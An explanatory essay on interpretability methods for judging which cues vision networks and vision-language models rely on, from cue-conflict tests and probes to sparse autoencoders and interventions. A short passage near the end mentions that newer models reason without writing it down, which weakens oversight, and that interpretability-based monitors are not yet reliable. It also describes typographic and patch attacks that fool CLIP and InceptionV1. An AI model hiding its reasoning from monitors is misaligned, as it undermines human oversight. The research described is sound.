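A network that answered "Red Sox" whenever it found the Boston logo would get all eight versions right if we treated the logo as the correct cue. But it would also answer "Red Sox" for a fan in a Boston cap, or for a Yankee standing in front of a Red Sox advertisement. An experimenter could check for this by moving the logo from the player's cap to the wall behind him. A person would then mostly stop using the logo as evidence of which team he plays for, but a network that had only learned to find the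 logo would still answer "Red Sox".

Qraitem and colleagues could reduce the effect by cropping each picture in ten ways and averaging the model's answers, because many of the crops left the logo out. They could also use another program to find logos and cover them. Covering the logos would remove one of the baseball classifier's best cues and make it rely more on beards.

### Altered logos and answers from memory

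A vision-language model can also get the right answer by relying on what it has learned about how the subject usually looks, rather than on the details of the picture. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, tested this by making small changes to pictures of familiar things, such as adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo or a fifth leg to a puma. They asked five leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to count the stripes or legs.

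All five models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. Their accuracy on the altered pictures averaged 17.05% across seven categories. They correctly answered 17.57% of the questions about altered shoe logos but only 0.44% of those about altered car logos, which usually took up less of the photograph. Three quarters of all their answers would have been correct for the familiar version. Removing the background raised average accuracy to about 38%, which suggests that recognising the whole scene had encouraged the models to give the familiar answer.

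But memory can't explain all the errors. Vo and colleagues also invented grids of dots and tally marks in which one cell broke the pattern. The models could not have memorised these grids from training, but they counted the marks in the odd cell correctly only 22% of the time. More than half of their wrong answers followed the pattern of the surrounding cells, so the models also filled in details from the rest of the picture. They may also have been bad at counting.

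*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) used mostly small numbers to try to separate poor counting from reliance on memory. Its 554 pairs of pictures included an ordinary rabbit and a rabbit with four ears. People answered 98.9% of the questions correctly for the ordinary pictures and 97.5% for the altered ones. The average accuracy of 16 models fell from 91.6% to 49.5%, and 77% of their errors on the altered pictures gave the usual number. If the models had only been miscounting, their errors should have been more spread out.

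Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the models must have recognised the parrot from the picture and then given the usual number. They did this far more often when a part was missing than when there was an extra one. Most of the tests, including those of GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, ran with the models' reasoning switched off. Switching it on in four of the other models raised their accuracy on altered pictures by about four percentage points.

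*Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar drop on a test that included altered fashion logos and patterns. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 78.3% on the original pictures to 46.7% on the altered ones. The test was deliberately hard, because the prompts mentioned the usual answer before asking the question. Giving the models an enlarged view of the altered part helped GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but did little for several models with public weights and made some of them worse.

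Stronger models have since overtaken all the ones that produced these results, so the exact scores matter less than the kind of error. In the Red Sox example, a vision-language model making this error could recognise the 2013 team by its shirts and then report a beard on a player whose beard the experimenter had removed. This reverses the beard shortcut, in which a classifier infers the team from the beard.

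That mistake would be some evidence that the model has a concept of the team, since the model would have to connect the Red Sox with a fact about them that isn't in the picture. But it would also make the model's description of the photograph unreliable, so an experimenter who asked what the player looked like couldn't take the answer "a beard" as proof that the model had detected one.

### Knowing the right cue and not using it

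A wrong answer in a cue-conflict test might mean that the network never learned to detect the right cue, or that it detected the cue but gave it too little weight.

There is some evidence that vision-language models have the second problem, neglect of available information. Vo and colleagues trained a probe, a small model that reads a chosen property from a network's activations, on the image-processing part of vision-language models. The probe could read the number of legs with 95.26% accuracy, while the five leading models gave the correct number for only about 2% of the altered animals. The developers of those five models don't release activations, so the probe must have been trained on other models, and the two figures aren't directly comparable. Alzahrani and colleagues found more direct evidence in 14 models with public weights. Making these models give more weight to the altered part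 of the picture raised their accuracy by 3.3 percentage points, although it gave them no new information. The improvement was small, so neglect may explain only some of the models' errors.

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues made the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training pictures, 95% of the waterbirds are over water and 95% of the landbirds are over land. An image classifier trained on these pictures can therefore do well on them by using the background, but it will then make many mistakes on waterbirds over land.

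Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson tested whether such a network had also learned to recognise the birds. In *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, they started with a network trained in the ordinary way, which was right about 75% of the time on the combination of bird and background where it did worst. They froze every layer except the last and retrained that one on a smaller set of pictures in which each kind of bird was equally common over water and over land. Accuracy on the worst combination rose to about 93%.

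Retraining the last layer can't teach the network to detect a beak or a webbed foot, so the earlier layers must already have represented the birds well. The network had been making mistakes because its last layer gave the background too much weight.

The network had a head start, though, because it had first been trained on ImageNet, which includes dozens of classes of birds. LaBonte and Muthukumar proved for a simple case that a network trained from random weights may not learn the right cue at all when a shortcut is nearly perfect. So we can't assume that every network that has learned a shortcut has also learned the right cue.

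An engineer could run the same test on a classifier that had learned to use beards. She would retrain only its last layer, using photographs in which beards were equally common on every team. If the classifier then recognised shaven players, its earlier layers must already have represented the logo or some other good cue. If it didn't, those layers might still represent such a cue in a form that a single layer can't use.

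She would also have learned that she could fix the problem by retraining one layer, which takes far less data and computing than starting again. But she would need to know that beards were the problem before she could collect the right photographs.

### Patterns that people cannot see

The eight versions test only cues that somebody thought to edit. The network may have reached the correct label by using a pattern that people have no word for, and there may be some patterns that people can't see at all.

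The main evidence for these comes from adversarial examples, such as the imperceptibly altered picture of a panda that a network labelled "gibbon". Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the faint changes often contain patterns that really help to predict the label, whereas many researchers had regarded adversarial examples as a fault in the network.

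To show this, they started with a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each training picture, they chose a new class at random, changed the picture slightly until a trained network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it to match. To a person, almost all the new labels looked wrong, such as "cat" on a picture of a dog.

They then trained a new network on this collection and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels. The network got about 63% right, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. The visible content of the training pictures had little connection with their labels, so the faint changes must have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs of cats.

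Gabriel Goh objected that the faint changes might also have included some visible features of cats. A second version of the experiment largely avoids this problem. The researchers moved every picture of a dog to the same wrong class, and did likewise for the other animals and vehicles, instead of choosing the new classes at random. A network that relied on what people can see would then learn the wrong label for dogs and mislabel ordinary photographs of them. The new network still got about 44% of the ordinary photographs right.

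Preetum Nakkiran replied that some adversarial examples are just faults. He constructed ones that changed a network's answers, but a new network trained on them learned nothing useful. His result is compatible with the original experiment, which showed only that many adversarial examples contain useful patterns.

In a later challenge, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues tested the same kinds of patterns with networks that learn without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of pictures. The invisible patterns were much less useful to these networks, while the visible features stayed useful. So the patterns seem to be more like shortcuts for one kind of training than natural categories.

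Photographs of baseball teams could contain patterns like these. If one newspaper supplied most of the Boston pictures, for example, its cameras or file compression might have left faint traces in them. The experiment by Ilyas and colleagues could be adapted to check. An experimenter could faintly change the Yankees photographs until a network labelled them "Red Sox", do the reverse with the Boston photographs, and train a new network on the changed photographs with their swapped labels. If the new network had learned from beards, it would get the teams the wrong way round on ordinary photographs. If it got most of them right, it would have to be using something the faint changes had added.

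### The same answers from different networks

Even a carefully edited photograph leaves some doubt about what the network responded to. Removing a beard also lightens the lower half of the face, changes the outline of the jaw, and may make the player look younger. The experimenter could test some of these possibilities by adding a shadow or a dark scarf to a clean-shaven chin. If the scarf had the same effect as a beard, it would be wrong to say the network was detecting facial hair.

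The edited pictures are also unusual. Hardly any Yankees had beards in 2013, so a network trained on that season would have had almost no examples of a bearded man in a Yankees cap. We might learn from its answer how it handles unusual pictures, but very little about how it recognised the ordinary ones. Covering the cues one at a time, as in the experiments that removed texture or shape, could reduce this problem, but a photograph with a grey rectangle over the player's chin is still unusual.

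A harder problem is that no set of eight scores would distinguish a system that has a concept of the team from one that doesn't. A lifelong fan also uses incidental cues and has to weigh them against the logo when they conflict. She might even decide that the bearded man in the Yankees cap was a Red Sox player. Her scores could look much like the ones in the table.

Two different networks could produce exactly those scores. The first has a separate weight for each cue, plus an extra weight for the combination of a beard and Fenway, and adds them up to get the label. The second uses the same cues to compute whether the player belongs to the Red Sox, represents the answer in one place, and uses it to choose the label. Only the second has a representation of the team that it could use for other tasks, but an experimenter who saw only the labels could not tell the two networks apart.

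## Evidence from inside the network

A researcher who wants to tell apart two networks that give the same answers has to examine the computation between the picture and the label. Recording it is easy, because the computer that runs a network can save every unit's activation for every picture, but interpreting millions of these numbers is much harder. In the interview by Mounk, David Bau reduces the problem to what information a network has and what information it uses. These can differ, as in the network that represented birds well but relied on the background.

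### Matching units to parts of pictures

One approach compares the parts of a picture that activate a unit with the parts that people have labelled. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) used a collection of pictures that covered 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. For objects and their parts, people had marked the exact pixels.

A unit in a convolutional network applies the same filter all over the picture, so it produces a coarse map of activations instead of a single number. Bau and colleagues enlarged each map to the size of the picture and kept only the areas where the activation was in that unit's top 0.5%. They then compared these areas with the pixels marked for each concept, across the whole collection:

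score = (pixels in both areas) / (pixels in either area)

A perfect match scores 1. They counted a unit as a detector if its best score was above 0.04, and named it after the concept with that score.

That is a lenient threshold. Suppose beards cover 100 pixels, a unit highlights 400, and 20 of those are beard. The score is 20/480, or about 0.042. The unit would count as a beard detector if no other concept scored higher, even though 95% of what it highlights is something else. Bau and colleagues report that changing the threshold changed the number of detectors but not how the networks ranked.

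Human raters also checked the names. Among the units that people could interpret in the last convolutional layer of one network, they accepted 71% of the automatic names and 91% of the descriptions that other people had written. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%.

One experiment tested whether single units are a sensible place to look for concepts. It replaced the 256 units of one layer with 256 mixtures of them, using a rotation, which loses no information. The next layer can undo the rotation, so the network can classify exactly as well as before. But the number of different concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. Training had therefore lined up some human concepts with single units, which wouldn't happen if any mixture were as good as any other. The result also means that we can't use a network's accuracy to judge how well its units match human concepts.

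The method can only choose names from a fixed list of concepts, which also limited the name it gave the airplane unit. It labelled one unit "crosswalk" that a person had labelled "horizontal lines". If the person was right, the unit would also respond to a pinstriped uniform, which the name "crosswalk" doesn't suggest.

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, allowed for concepts being spread over many units. Using the same labelled pictures, they learned a weight for each unit so that the weighted sum of the activation maps covered the concept as closely as possible. For most concepts, a combination of units did better than the best single unit, and the same unit often helped with several concepts. But the researchers chose each concept and fitted the weights to it, so a good fit doesn't show that later layers combine the units in the same way.

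Both methods could find a beard or a logo if someone had marked them in the pictures. A team is harder to find because a Red Sox player's outline looks like any other player's, so a unit can single out Red Sox players only by responding to something else visible, such as the uniform.

### A baseball and a great white shark

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) reports a case, involving a baseball, in which a network's categories fail to match human ones. The network, Google's InceptionV1, sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

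Researchers ran one million training photographs through the network and recorded one layer's activations at a random place in each. This gave a million lists of up to several hundred numbers. A program arranged the lists on a flat map, with similar ones close together. The researchers then divided the map into a grid and averaged the lists in each cell. For each cell, they generated a picture that would produce roughly that average in the network, and estimated which label the cell supported most.

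Much of the resulting atlas is easy to recognise. One region contains eyes, fur and noses, another contains fruit sorted mostly by colour, and a path leads from water to beach to rocky cliffs. The atlas also has a region of people, although very few ImageNet classes are about people, and this region supports labels such as "hammer", "bow tie" and "basketball". The people in it have a fairly uniform skin colour, and Carter and colleagues suspect that this reflects the training photographs.

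An atlas can also show what distinguishes two classes. When the researchers compared "grey whale" with "great white shark", one picture on the shark side looked like the red stitching on a baseball. The detector behind it seemed to respond both to stitching and to a shark's white teeth and pink inner mouth. Apart from sharks, it mostly supported labels for balls, most strongly "baseball".

Pasting a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale changed the network's top label to "great white shark". Pasting on a larger one changed the label to "baseball".

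They then tested ten patches of this kind, each on 1,000 training photographs of the relevant class. To check whether covering part of the picture was enough to change the label, they compared the patches with squares of random noise. The patches changed the label to the intended one in about 2 in 5 photographs, or about half if the researchers could choose the best corner and size. They tested only one network, and these rates combine all ten patches, so the baseball's own rate could be higher or lower.

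If InceptionV1 represented baseballs and sharks' mouths separately, adding the baseball should have made "baseball" more likely without making "great white shark" more likely. A person looking at the edited picture sees a whale and a baseball. The network put stitching and teeth in one category and used the rest of the picture to tell them apart, which fails when a baseball appears in the sea. An ordinary test set would be unlikely to reveal this failure, because it contains very few photographs of whales with baseballs.

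Unlike the beard shortcut, the shark error comes from a resemblance and not from a correlation in the data. The Red Sox really did have beards in 2013, but sharks don't appear with baseballs. Another patch, of noodles, worked more like the beards. Adding it to a photograph of a frying pan made "wok" more likely, though the effect was weaker. Carter and colleagues suspect that noodles appeared more often in woks than in frying pans in the training set.

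An atlas comparing the Red Sox with the Yankees could show cap logos, and also patches of beard on Boston's side, even if nobody had thought to look for beards. But it shows only what appears in the sampled photographs, and each cell depicts something visible, so it is poorly suited to finding a representation of the team as an organisation.

### People and places in CLIP

Some units in CLIP come much closer to human concepts. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons in artificial neural networks* (2021) compares CLIP's Spider-Man unit with cells neuroscientists had found in the human brain. The most famous of those cells responded to photographs and sketches of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name, but not to other names. CLIP also has units for other famous people, regions of the world and facial expressions. A drawing and a written name share almost no texture or outline with a photograph,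 so a unit that responds to all of them must respond to something more abstract than a visual pattern.

Even so, the match with human concepts isn't exact. The Spider-Man unit also responds to ordinary spiders and to the word "spider". People associate Spider-Man with spiders, but they don't treat the two as the same thing. A unit for Boston might similarly respond to Fenway Park, the Red Sox and the city's name, in which case it wouldn't distinguish the team from the city.

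Because CLIP connects pictures with words, text in an image can also override what the image shows. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. When they put dollar signs over a photograph of a poodle, CLIP classified it as a piggy bank, because one of its units responds both to piggy banks and to written symbols for money. A fan's "Yankees" sign could similarly cause CLIP to misidentify the Red Sox in a photograph.

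The OpenAI researchers couldn't find a unit for everything CLIP recognises. CLIP could often tell that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, and sometimes in which neighbourhood, but they found no San Francisco unit. The city didn't seem to be a simple combination of units for "California" and "city" either. The researchers thought the information was probably stored as a direction across many units, or in some more complicated form.

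The published units closest to a baseball team include the NFL merchandise unit in CLIP and the Adidas logo units in the fashion network, but none represents a single team.

### Do units have several unrelated meanings?

Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to things that seem unrelated. The standard example is a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation has been superposition. On this account, a network has more features to represent than units, so it spreads each feature over several units and lets unrelated features share them. Sharing does little harm if the features rarely occur together, as with sharks and baseballs.

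Nick Cammarata, who helped make the cat-and-car unit famous in 2020, now thinks this explanation was a mistake. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports his new explanation, that both images contain a pointed V shape. The unit also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, and rounded shapes reduce its activation. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train also activate the unit. It adds that Cammarata revised his essay on 30 October to say that the unit does detect cats and cars, and that the V is the feature they share.

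Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the essay at length in *I Can See Everything*. Cammarata found more than a hundred units in InceptionV1 that detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he counted each unit's high and low activations separately. He estimated that about 90% of these had one main function, often with small offshoots, and about 7% had two related functions. One unit in another language model responded mostly to "pr", but also to strings of apparently random characters and to some Bengali. Cammarata found that the strings encoded words containing "pr", and that the Bengali translated to such words too.

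Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that this definition of a single meaning is too loose and said several of the examples still look polysemantic to him. Mowshowitz also warns against directly comparing the 90% with the figure of under 2% from an earlier project, because the two measured different things.

One can always invent a description broad enough to cover everything a unit responds to. The V shape is more convincing than such a description because it also covers flames and bullet trains, which nobody would have predicted from "cats and cars". The stitching detector may have a similar explanation, such as a row of short marks where red meets white. Showing the network a red jacket with a white zip would help test this. If the description held up, the detector would match a pattern that people can describe, though not "baseball" or "shark".

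Similarly, a "beard unit" that also responded to dark scarves would have a clear meaning, but "beard" would be the wrong name for it.

### Sparse autoencoders

If features are spread over many units, a researcher needs a way to separate them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Each feature is a fixed pattern across the units. For a list of activations *a*, the autoencoder gives each feature *i* a strength *f*ᵢ that is either zero or positive, multiplies each pattern by its strength, and adds up the results to get a reconstruction *â*. In a basic version, training lowers

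‖*a* − *â*‖² + *λ* × (*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of the strengths to zero, and *λ* sets the weight of this penalty.

In an invented example, a layer has only two units, whose outputs can be negative, and represents three features. A cap produces the activations (1, 0), a beard (−0.5, 0.87) and a stadium wall (−0.5, −0.87). Neither unit has a single meaning. The second, for example, goes up for beards and down for walls. A photograph with a cap and a beard gives (0.5, 0.87). The autoencoder could reconstruct this from one part cap and one part beard, or from two parts cap, two parts beard and one part wall, because equal amounts of all three cancel out. The total strength is 2 for the first reconstruction and 5 for the second, so the penalty is lower for the first, which correctly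 describes the photograph.

Unlike Network Dissection, sparse autoencoders need no list of concepts. In InceptionV1, they have split some of the polysemantic units into features that are easier to describe. This does not settle whether Cammarata is right that the units were clear to begin with, and the two claims could both be partly true.

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, built a dictionary of 32,000 features for DINOv2, a vision network that Meta trained on pictures without labels or captions. To estimate depth, the network used three kinds of cue that people are also known to use. Some of the features it used for classification, however, were active everywhere in a picture except on the object. A feature that responds to a rabbit's surroundings only when a rabbit is there can help to identify a rabbit, but people have no such category. The equivalent in baseball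 would be a feature that responds to the grass and the crowd, but only around a player.

Training with text seems to affect which features an autoencoder finds. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) found a feature in CLIP that responded to quite different pictures associated with Brazil, but nothing in DINOv2 that did so as reliably. The Red Sox's cap, ballpark and players also look nothing alike, so a Red Sox feature should be more likely in a network trained with captions than in one trained only on pictures.

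A classifier with thirty outputs would probably have a "Red Sox" feature too, at least in its last layers, because it has to produce that label. That feature would be poor evidence of a team concept, because it might only add up cues from caps and beards.

The features also depend on the dictionary's size. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) found that a larger dictionary often splits one feature into several narrower ones. A small dictionary might have one feature for "baseball player", while a larger one might have separate features for each team, or for bearded players by day and by night. So we can't count the network's concepts just by counting features.

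A more worrying problem is that autoencoders can find readable features in language models with random weights, which have learned nothing. On common measures, these features can look about as interpretable as those from trained models, possibly because the input already has this structure and a random network largely preserves it. So a beard feature might be evidence that the photographs contain beards, but very little evidence of what the network has learned. Running the same autoencoder on an untrained copy of the network would be a sensible check.

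### Testing for a chosen concept

A researcher who already suspects that a network uses beards to recognise the Red Sox can test for this directly. Been Kim, Martin Wattenberg and other colleagues developed one way to do this in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2018).

The researcher collects pictures of bearded men and a comparison set of other pictures, and records one layer's activations for all of them. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets. The direction in which activations become more "bearded" is the concept activation vector, *v*. The researcher then calculates whether a small step along *v* would raise the network's score for "Red Sox" in each of a set of photographs of the team. The concept's score is the fraction of photographs for which it would, so 90 out of 100 gives 0.9. Because even a meaningless direction produces a score, Kim and colleagues repeated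 the procedure with many random sets of pictures and kept only concepts whose scores differed reliably from those of random directions.

To test the method where they knew the right answer, the researchers trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them. The captions were always correct in some versions and often wrong in others. The researchers measured how much each network relied on the captions by testing its accuracy on pictures without them. The scores from the concept vectors closely matched these results. In a separate test on ordinary networks, an "East Asian" concept counted towards the label "ping-pong ball", which supports what Stock and Cisse had found by inspecting pictures.

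The score counts how often a step along *v* helps, but not how much. A network that gave beards a tiny weight in every photograph would get the same 1.0 as one that used only beards. The vector also depends on the researcher's choice of pictures. If most of the bearded men in the collection are standing outdoors, the vector will partly point towards trees. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) found that changing the labelled pictures could substantially change the explanation of the same network.

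The logo is easier to test than the team, because an experimenter can paste it onto all kinds of pictures. To test for the team, the researcher would have to supply photographs of Red Sox players, and the linear classifier would learn whatever those photographs had in common. If they all came from 2013, when many of the players had beards, the vector for "team" might mostly represent beards. The test would then have the same problem it was meant to investigate.

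### Why reading a concept doesn't show its use

The linear classifier behind a concept vector is a probe. On its own, a probe can only show what information the network has, which is Bau's question. That might include anything visible in the photograph, because the early layers keep much of the picture. A network that chooses the team entirely by the logo could still contain enough information about beards for a probe to detect them accurately.

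The probe may also learn the categories itself, rather than find them in the network. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tested this on language models by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label, which a probe could get right only by memorising it. Probes with an extra layer learned the random labels almost as well as they learned real grammatical categories. A probe for baseball could similarly learn which team each player belongs to from his face, even if the network had never grouped the players by team. Testing the probe on players it hasn't seen would help show whether it had done this.

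In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) trained models on tasks where a grammatical property, such as the tense of a verb, did not help them find the answer. Probes still recovered such properties well above chance, even when the property varied at random in the data.

In *Fact Finding* (2023), Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to go beyond a probe. They studied how a small language model completes sentences about whether athletes play baseball, basketball or American football. With a linear probe, they could read the sport from the activations at the end of the athlete's name after only a few layers, but they couldn't work out in detail how the individual units looked it up.

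An intervention gives stronger evidence that a network uses a concept, because the researcher changes an internal state and observes whether the output changes. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) did this with a scene-classifying network in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*. They switched off the four units, out of 512 in one layer, that mattered most for "ski resort". These units responded to things such as snow and mountains. Accuracy at telling ski resorts from other places fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. Switching off the 20 most important units reduced it to 53.5%, close to guessing. When they kept those 20 and switched off the other 492, accuracy was still 77.7%.

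These results are hard to explain unless the network uses the units to recognise ski resorts. They conflict slightly with Freiesleben's observation that removing units named after a concept usually does little damage. Much of the difference comes from how researchers choose the units. Bau, Zhu and colleagues chose them by their effect on the label, whereas a unit chosen only because it matches the outline of an airplane may have little effect.

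An engineer could turn down the network's beard feature as it processes the 2013 photographs and measure how far the probability of "Red Sox" falls, then do the same with the logo feature. This avoids the unnaturally smooth chin left by editing the beard out of the picture, but setting a feature to zero may put the network in a state that no real photograph produces. Copying the feature's activation from a photograph of a shaven player at least gives it a normal value. Other units may also take over when one is switched off, so a small effect doesn't prove that the network never used that unit.

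Interventions can also distinguish the two networks that gave identical scores in the test with eight versions of each photograph. This works rather poorly with a classifier, because the label is the only answer to check. With a vision-language model, the engineer could keep the same photograph, replace the internal state for "Red Sox" with the one for "Yankees", and ask about the player's ballpark, city and rivals. The model would have something that works like a concept of the team if all the answers changed to fit the Yankees, and something closer to a label if only the name changed.

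### Chess concepts that grandmasters had to learn

The methods described so far work best when people already have the concept. Researchers used AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself, to look for concepts that people lacked.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, started with concepts that human players use, such as the balance of pieces and the safety of the king, and trained probes to read them from the network. Many of these concepts became readable as training went on, although nobody had taught them to the program. This is good evidence that human and machine categories converge to some extent, but a probe doesn't show that the network uses the concept.

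In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues then looked for unfamiliar concepts in AlphaZero, which chooses a move by exploring possible continuations. They compared the activations along a continuation it preferred with those along a worse one, and searched for a direction along which the activations were consistently higher for the better continuation. They required the direction to involve few units, for much the same reason that autoencoders penalise total activation strength.

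Most candidate concepts were no use, so the researchers filtered them twice. To test whether a concept could be taught, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it. They kept the concept if the weaker version then chose the stronger program's moves more often in new positions of the same kind. To test whether a concept was new, they compared activations from AlphaZero's games with activations from games between people. They kept the concept if the activations from human games explained it less well than those from AlphaZero's games.

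Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the remaining concepts. They studied AlphaZero's moves in those positions and attempted a new set, on which all four did better. The sample is small, and some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the puzzles. But this result is the best evidence so far that a machine can have concepts that experts lack but can learn. It also weakens Boge's worry that people couldn't identify such features without already having the concept.

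The grandmasters learned from examples rather than definitions, and the researchers found the concepts hard to put into words. Coaches could be taught the unnamed ball paths from the basketball study the same way, by showing them a set of possessions and then testing whether they could identify the team in new ones. Chess has the advantage that better moves tend to win games, whereas a coach who learned to see the paths might only have learned a quirk of one season's data.

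### Automatic names and current research

Networks can have thousands of features to name, so researchers increasingly use other models to name them. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) trained a system to write a short phrase describing the image regions that most activate a unit. The paper used these phrases to find units that responded to written text in a network for which text was a misleading cue. Removing those units made the network more reliable. A useful standard for a name is whether it predicts the effect of removing the unit, as the name "text" did here.

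*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that proposes a description of a unit, generates or edits pictures to test it, and revises it. If its first guess were "beard", the system could test the unit on pictures of a scarf and a shadow before settling on a name. This would catch many bad names, but only if the system tested the right alternatives.

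Naming a unit after what activates it most strongly can also hide weaker responses that affect the network's labels. For example, a unit may respond most strongly to beards and weakly to dark collars. If collars are far more common than beards in the photographs, the weak responses could influence the labels more than the strong ones, but the unit would still be named "beard".

The two largest research groups in this area have moved away from trying to explain networks completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith and colleagues (2025) report that Google DeepMind's team now focuses on specific problems and measures its progress on them. Earlier that year, the team found that simple probes detected harmful requests in unfamiliar settings better than sparse autoencoders did. An engineer who knows what to look for might likewise find a probe for beards or logos more useful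 than a full dictionary.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic. The team used to try to break models down into interpretable components and describe how these work together. It now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people catch less by reading their output. Another is that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce.

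Translating activations into text has worked better. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces a method that turns a language model's activations into readable sentences. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools on models in use, but the tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

A translation of a network's internal state has to use words that people already have. Suppose a vision-language model had an internal state for a bearded man in front of a green wall. A translator might well describe it as "a Red Sox player", because that is the nearest familiar phrase and would usually have been true in October 2013. An engineer could find the mistake by replacing the state with one from a photograph of a clean-shaven Red Sox player and checking whether the description changed.

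## Comparisons with human judgements of similarity

Researchers can also compare a network's categories with people's without describing the network's internal states in words. They ask people which pictures in a set belong together, then use the network's activations to calculate which of those pictures it represents as most alike. How closely the two results match is a measure of representational alignment.

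In the common odd-one-out task, a person looks at three pictures and picks the one least like the other two. Much of the research uses THINGS, a collection of pictures of 1,854 kinds of object. *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) compared a wide range of image networks with 1.46 million choices that 5,301 crowdworkers made about these pictures.

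### How to calculate a network's choice

An image classifier has no output for "odd one out", so researchers calculate its choice from a late layer. Each picture produces a list of activations there. The similarity of two lists *a* and *b* is usually

(*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ × ‖*b*‖)

The top line multiplies each activation in one list by the matching activation in the other and adds up the products. The bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two lists, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared activations. The two most similar pictures form a pair, and the remaining picture is the network's odd one out.

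In an invented example, a layer has only two units, one for round outlines and one for sports equipment. A baseball produces the activations (4, 3), a bat (0, 5) and an orange (5, 0). The baseball and the bat have a similarity of 0.6, the baseball and the orange 0.8, and the bat and the orange 0, so the network's odd one out is the bat. Most people would probably pick the orange, because the ball and the bat are used in the same game.

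Halving the output of the "round" unit raises the similarity of the baseball and the bat to 0.83 and lowers that of the baseball and the orange to 0.55, so the orange becomes the odd one out. The network already contained the information needed to match people's choice, but roundness had too much weight. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore tested each network before and after adjusting its activations to match people's choices as closely as possible. They tested the adjustment on objects they had not used to learn it.

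No system can match everyone, because people disagree. If 15 out of 25 people pick the orange, 8 the bat and 2 the baseball, the best answer matches only 60% of them. The researchers who collected the choices used 25 answers to each of 1,000 sets of pictures to estimate that the highest possible score was about 67%, while guessing scores 33%.

### Which networks agree with people

Networks that classified photographs more accurately were barely more likely to agree with people. Across all the networks, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and unadjusted odd-one-out accuracy was only 0.10. Odd-one-out scores varied considerably with the training objective, even among networks of the same design, but varied little between designs trained on the same objective. Adding more weights had no consistent effect on the scores.

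The training data mattered much more. Networks trained on captioned images, or on a labelled collection far larger than ImageNet, reached 60% to 61.5% after the adjustment. But results varied little across captioned collections ranging from 400 million to 6.6 billion images, so Muttenthaler and colleagues doubted that more data would close the gap. A statistical model fitted directly to people's choices, without using the pictures, scored about 64%.

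They also used that statistical model to sort the choices by the property that best explained them, such as two of the three objects being animals. Networks did well when the property was food or animals and badly when it was sport or royalty, especially networks trained only on ImageNet. The networks trained on captions or on the very large labelled collection did much better on sport.

The weakness with sport is easy to understand, because a baseball and a bat, like the players on a team, are not connected by how they look. But sport also explained relatively few of people's choices in THINGS, so it is harder to measure.

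Newer vision-language models can answer the question in words, though this does not always help. E, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition via Behavior-Derived Semantic Dimensions*, tested three sizes of Qwen3-VL, a model with public weights. When it had to answer immediately, it matched people's choices only 37% to 41% of the time, and the largest version did worst. Reasoning step by step raised this to between 52% and 55%, still below what the best image networks reached in 2022, although those networks had an adjustment fitted to human choices.

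Models with private weights seem to do better. Athreya and Malladi tested 23 of them in *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026). Ten agreed with people's most common choice of odd one out more often than the best image network did. None of seven small models with public weights did better than someone could by guessing. Their poor results may partly come from the same problem that Qwen3-VL had with immediate answers.

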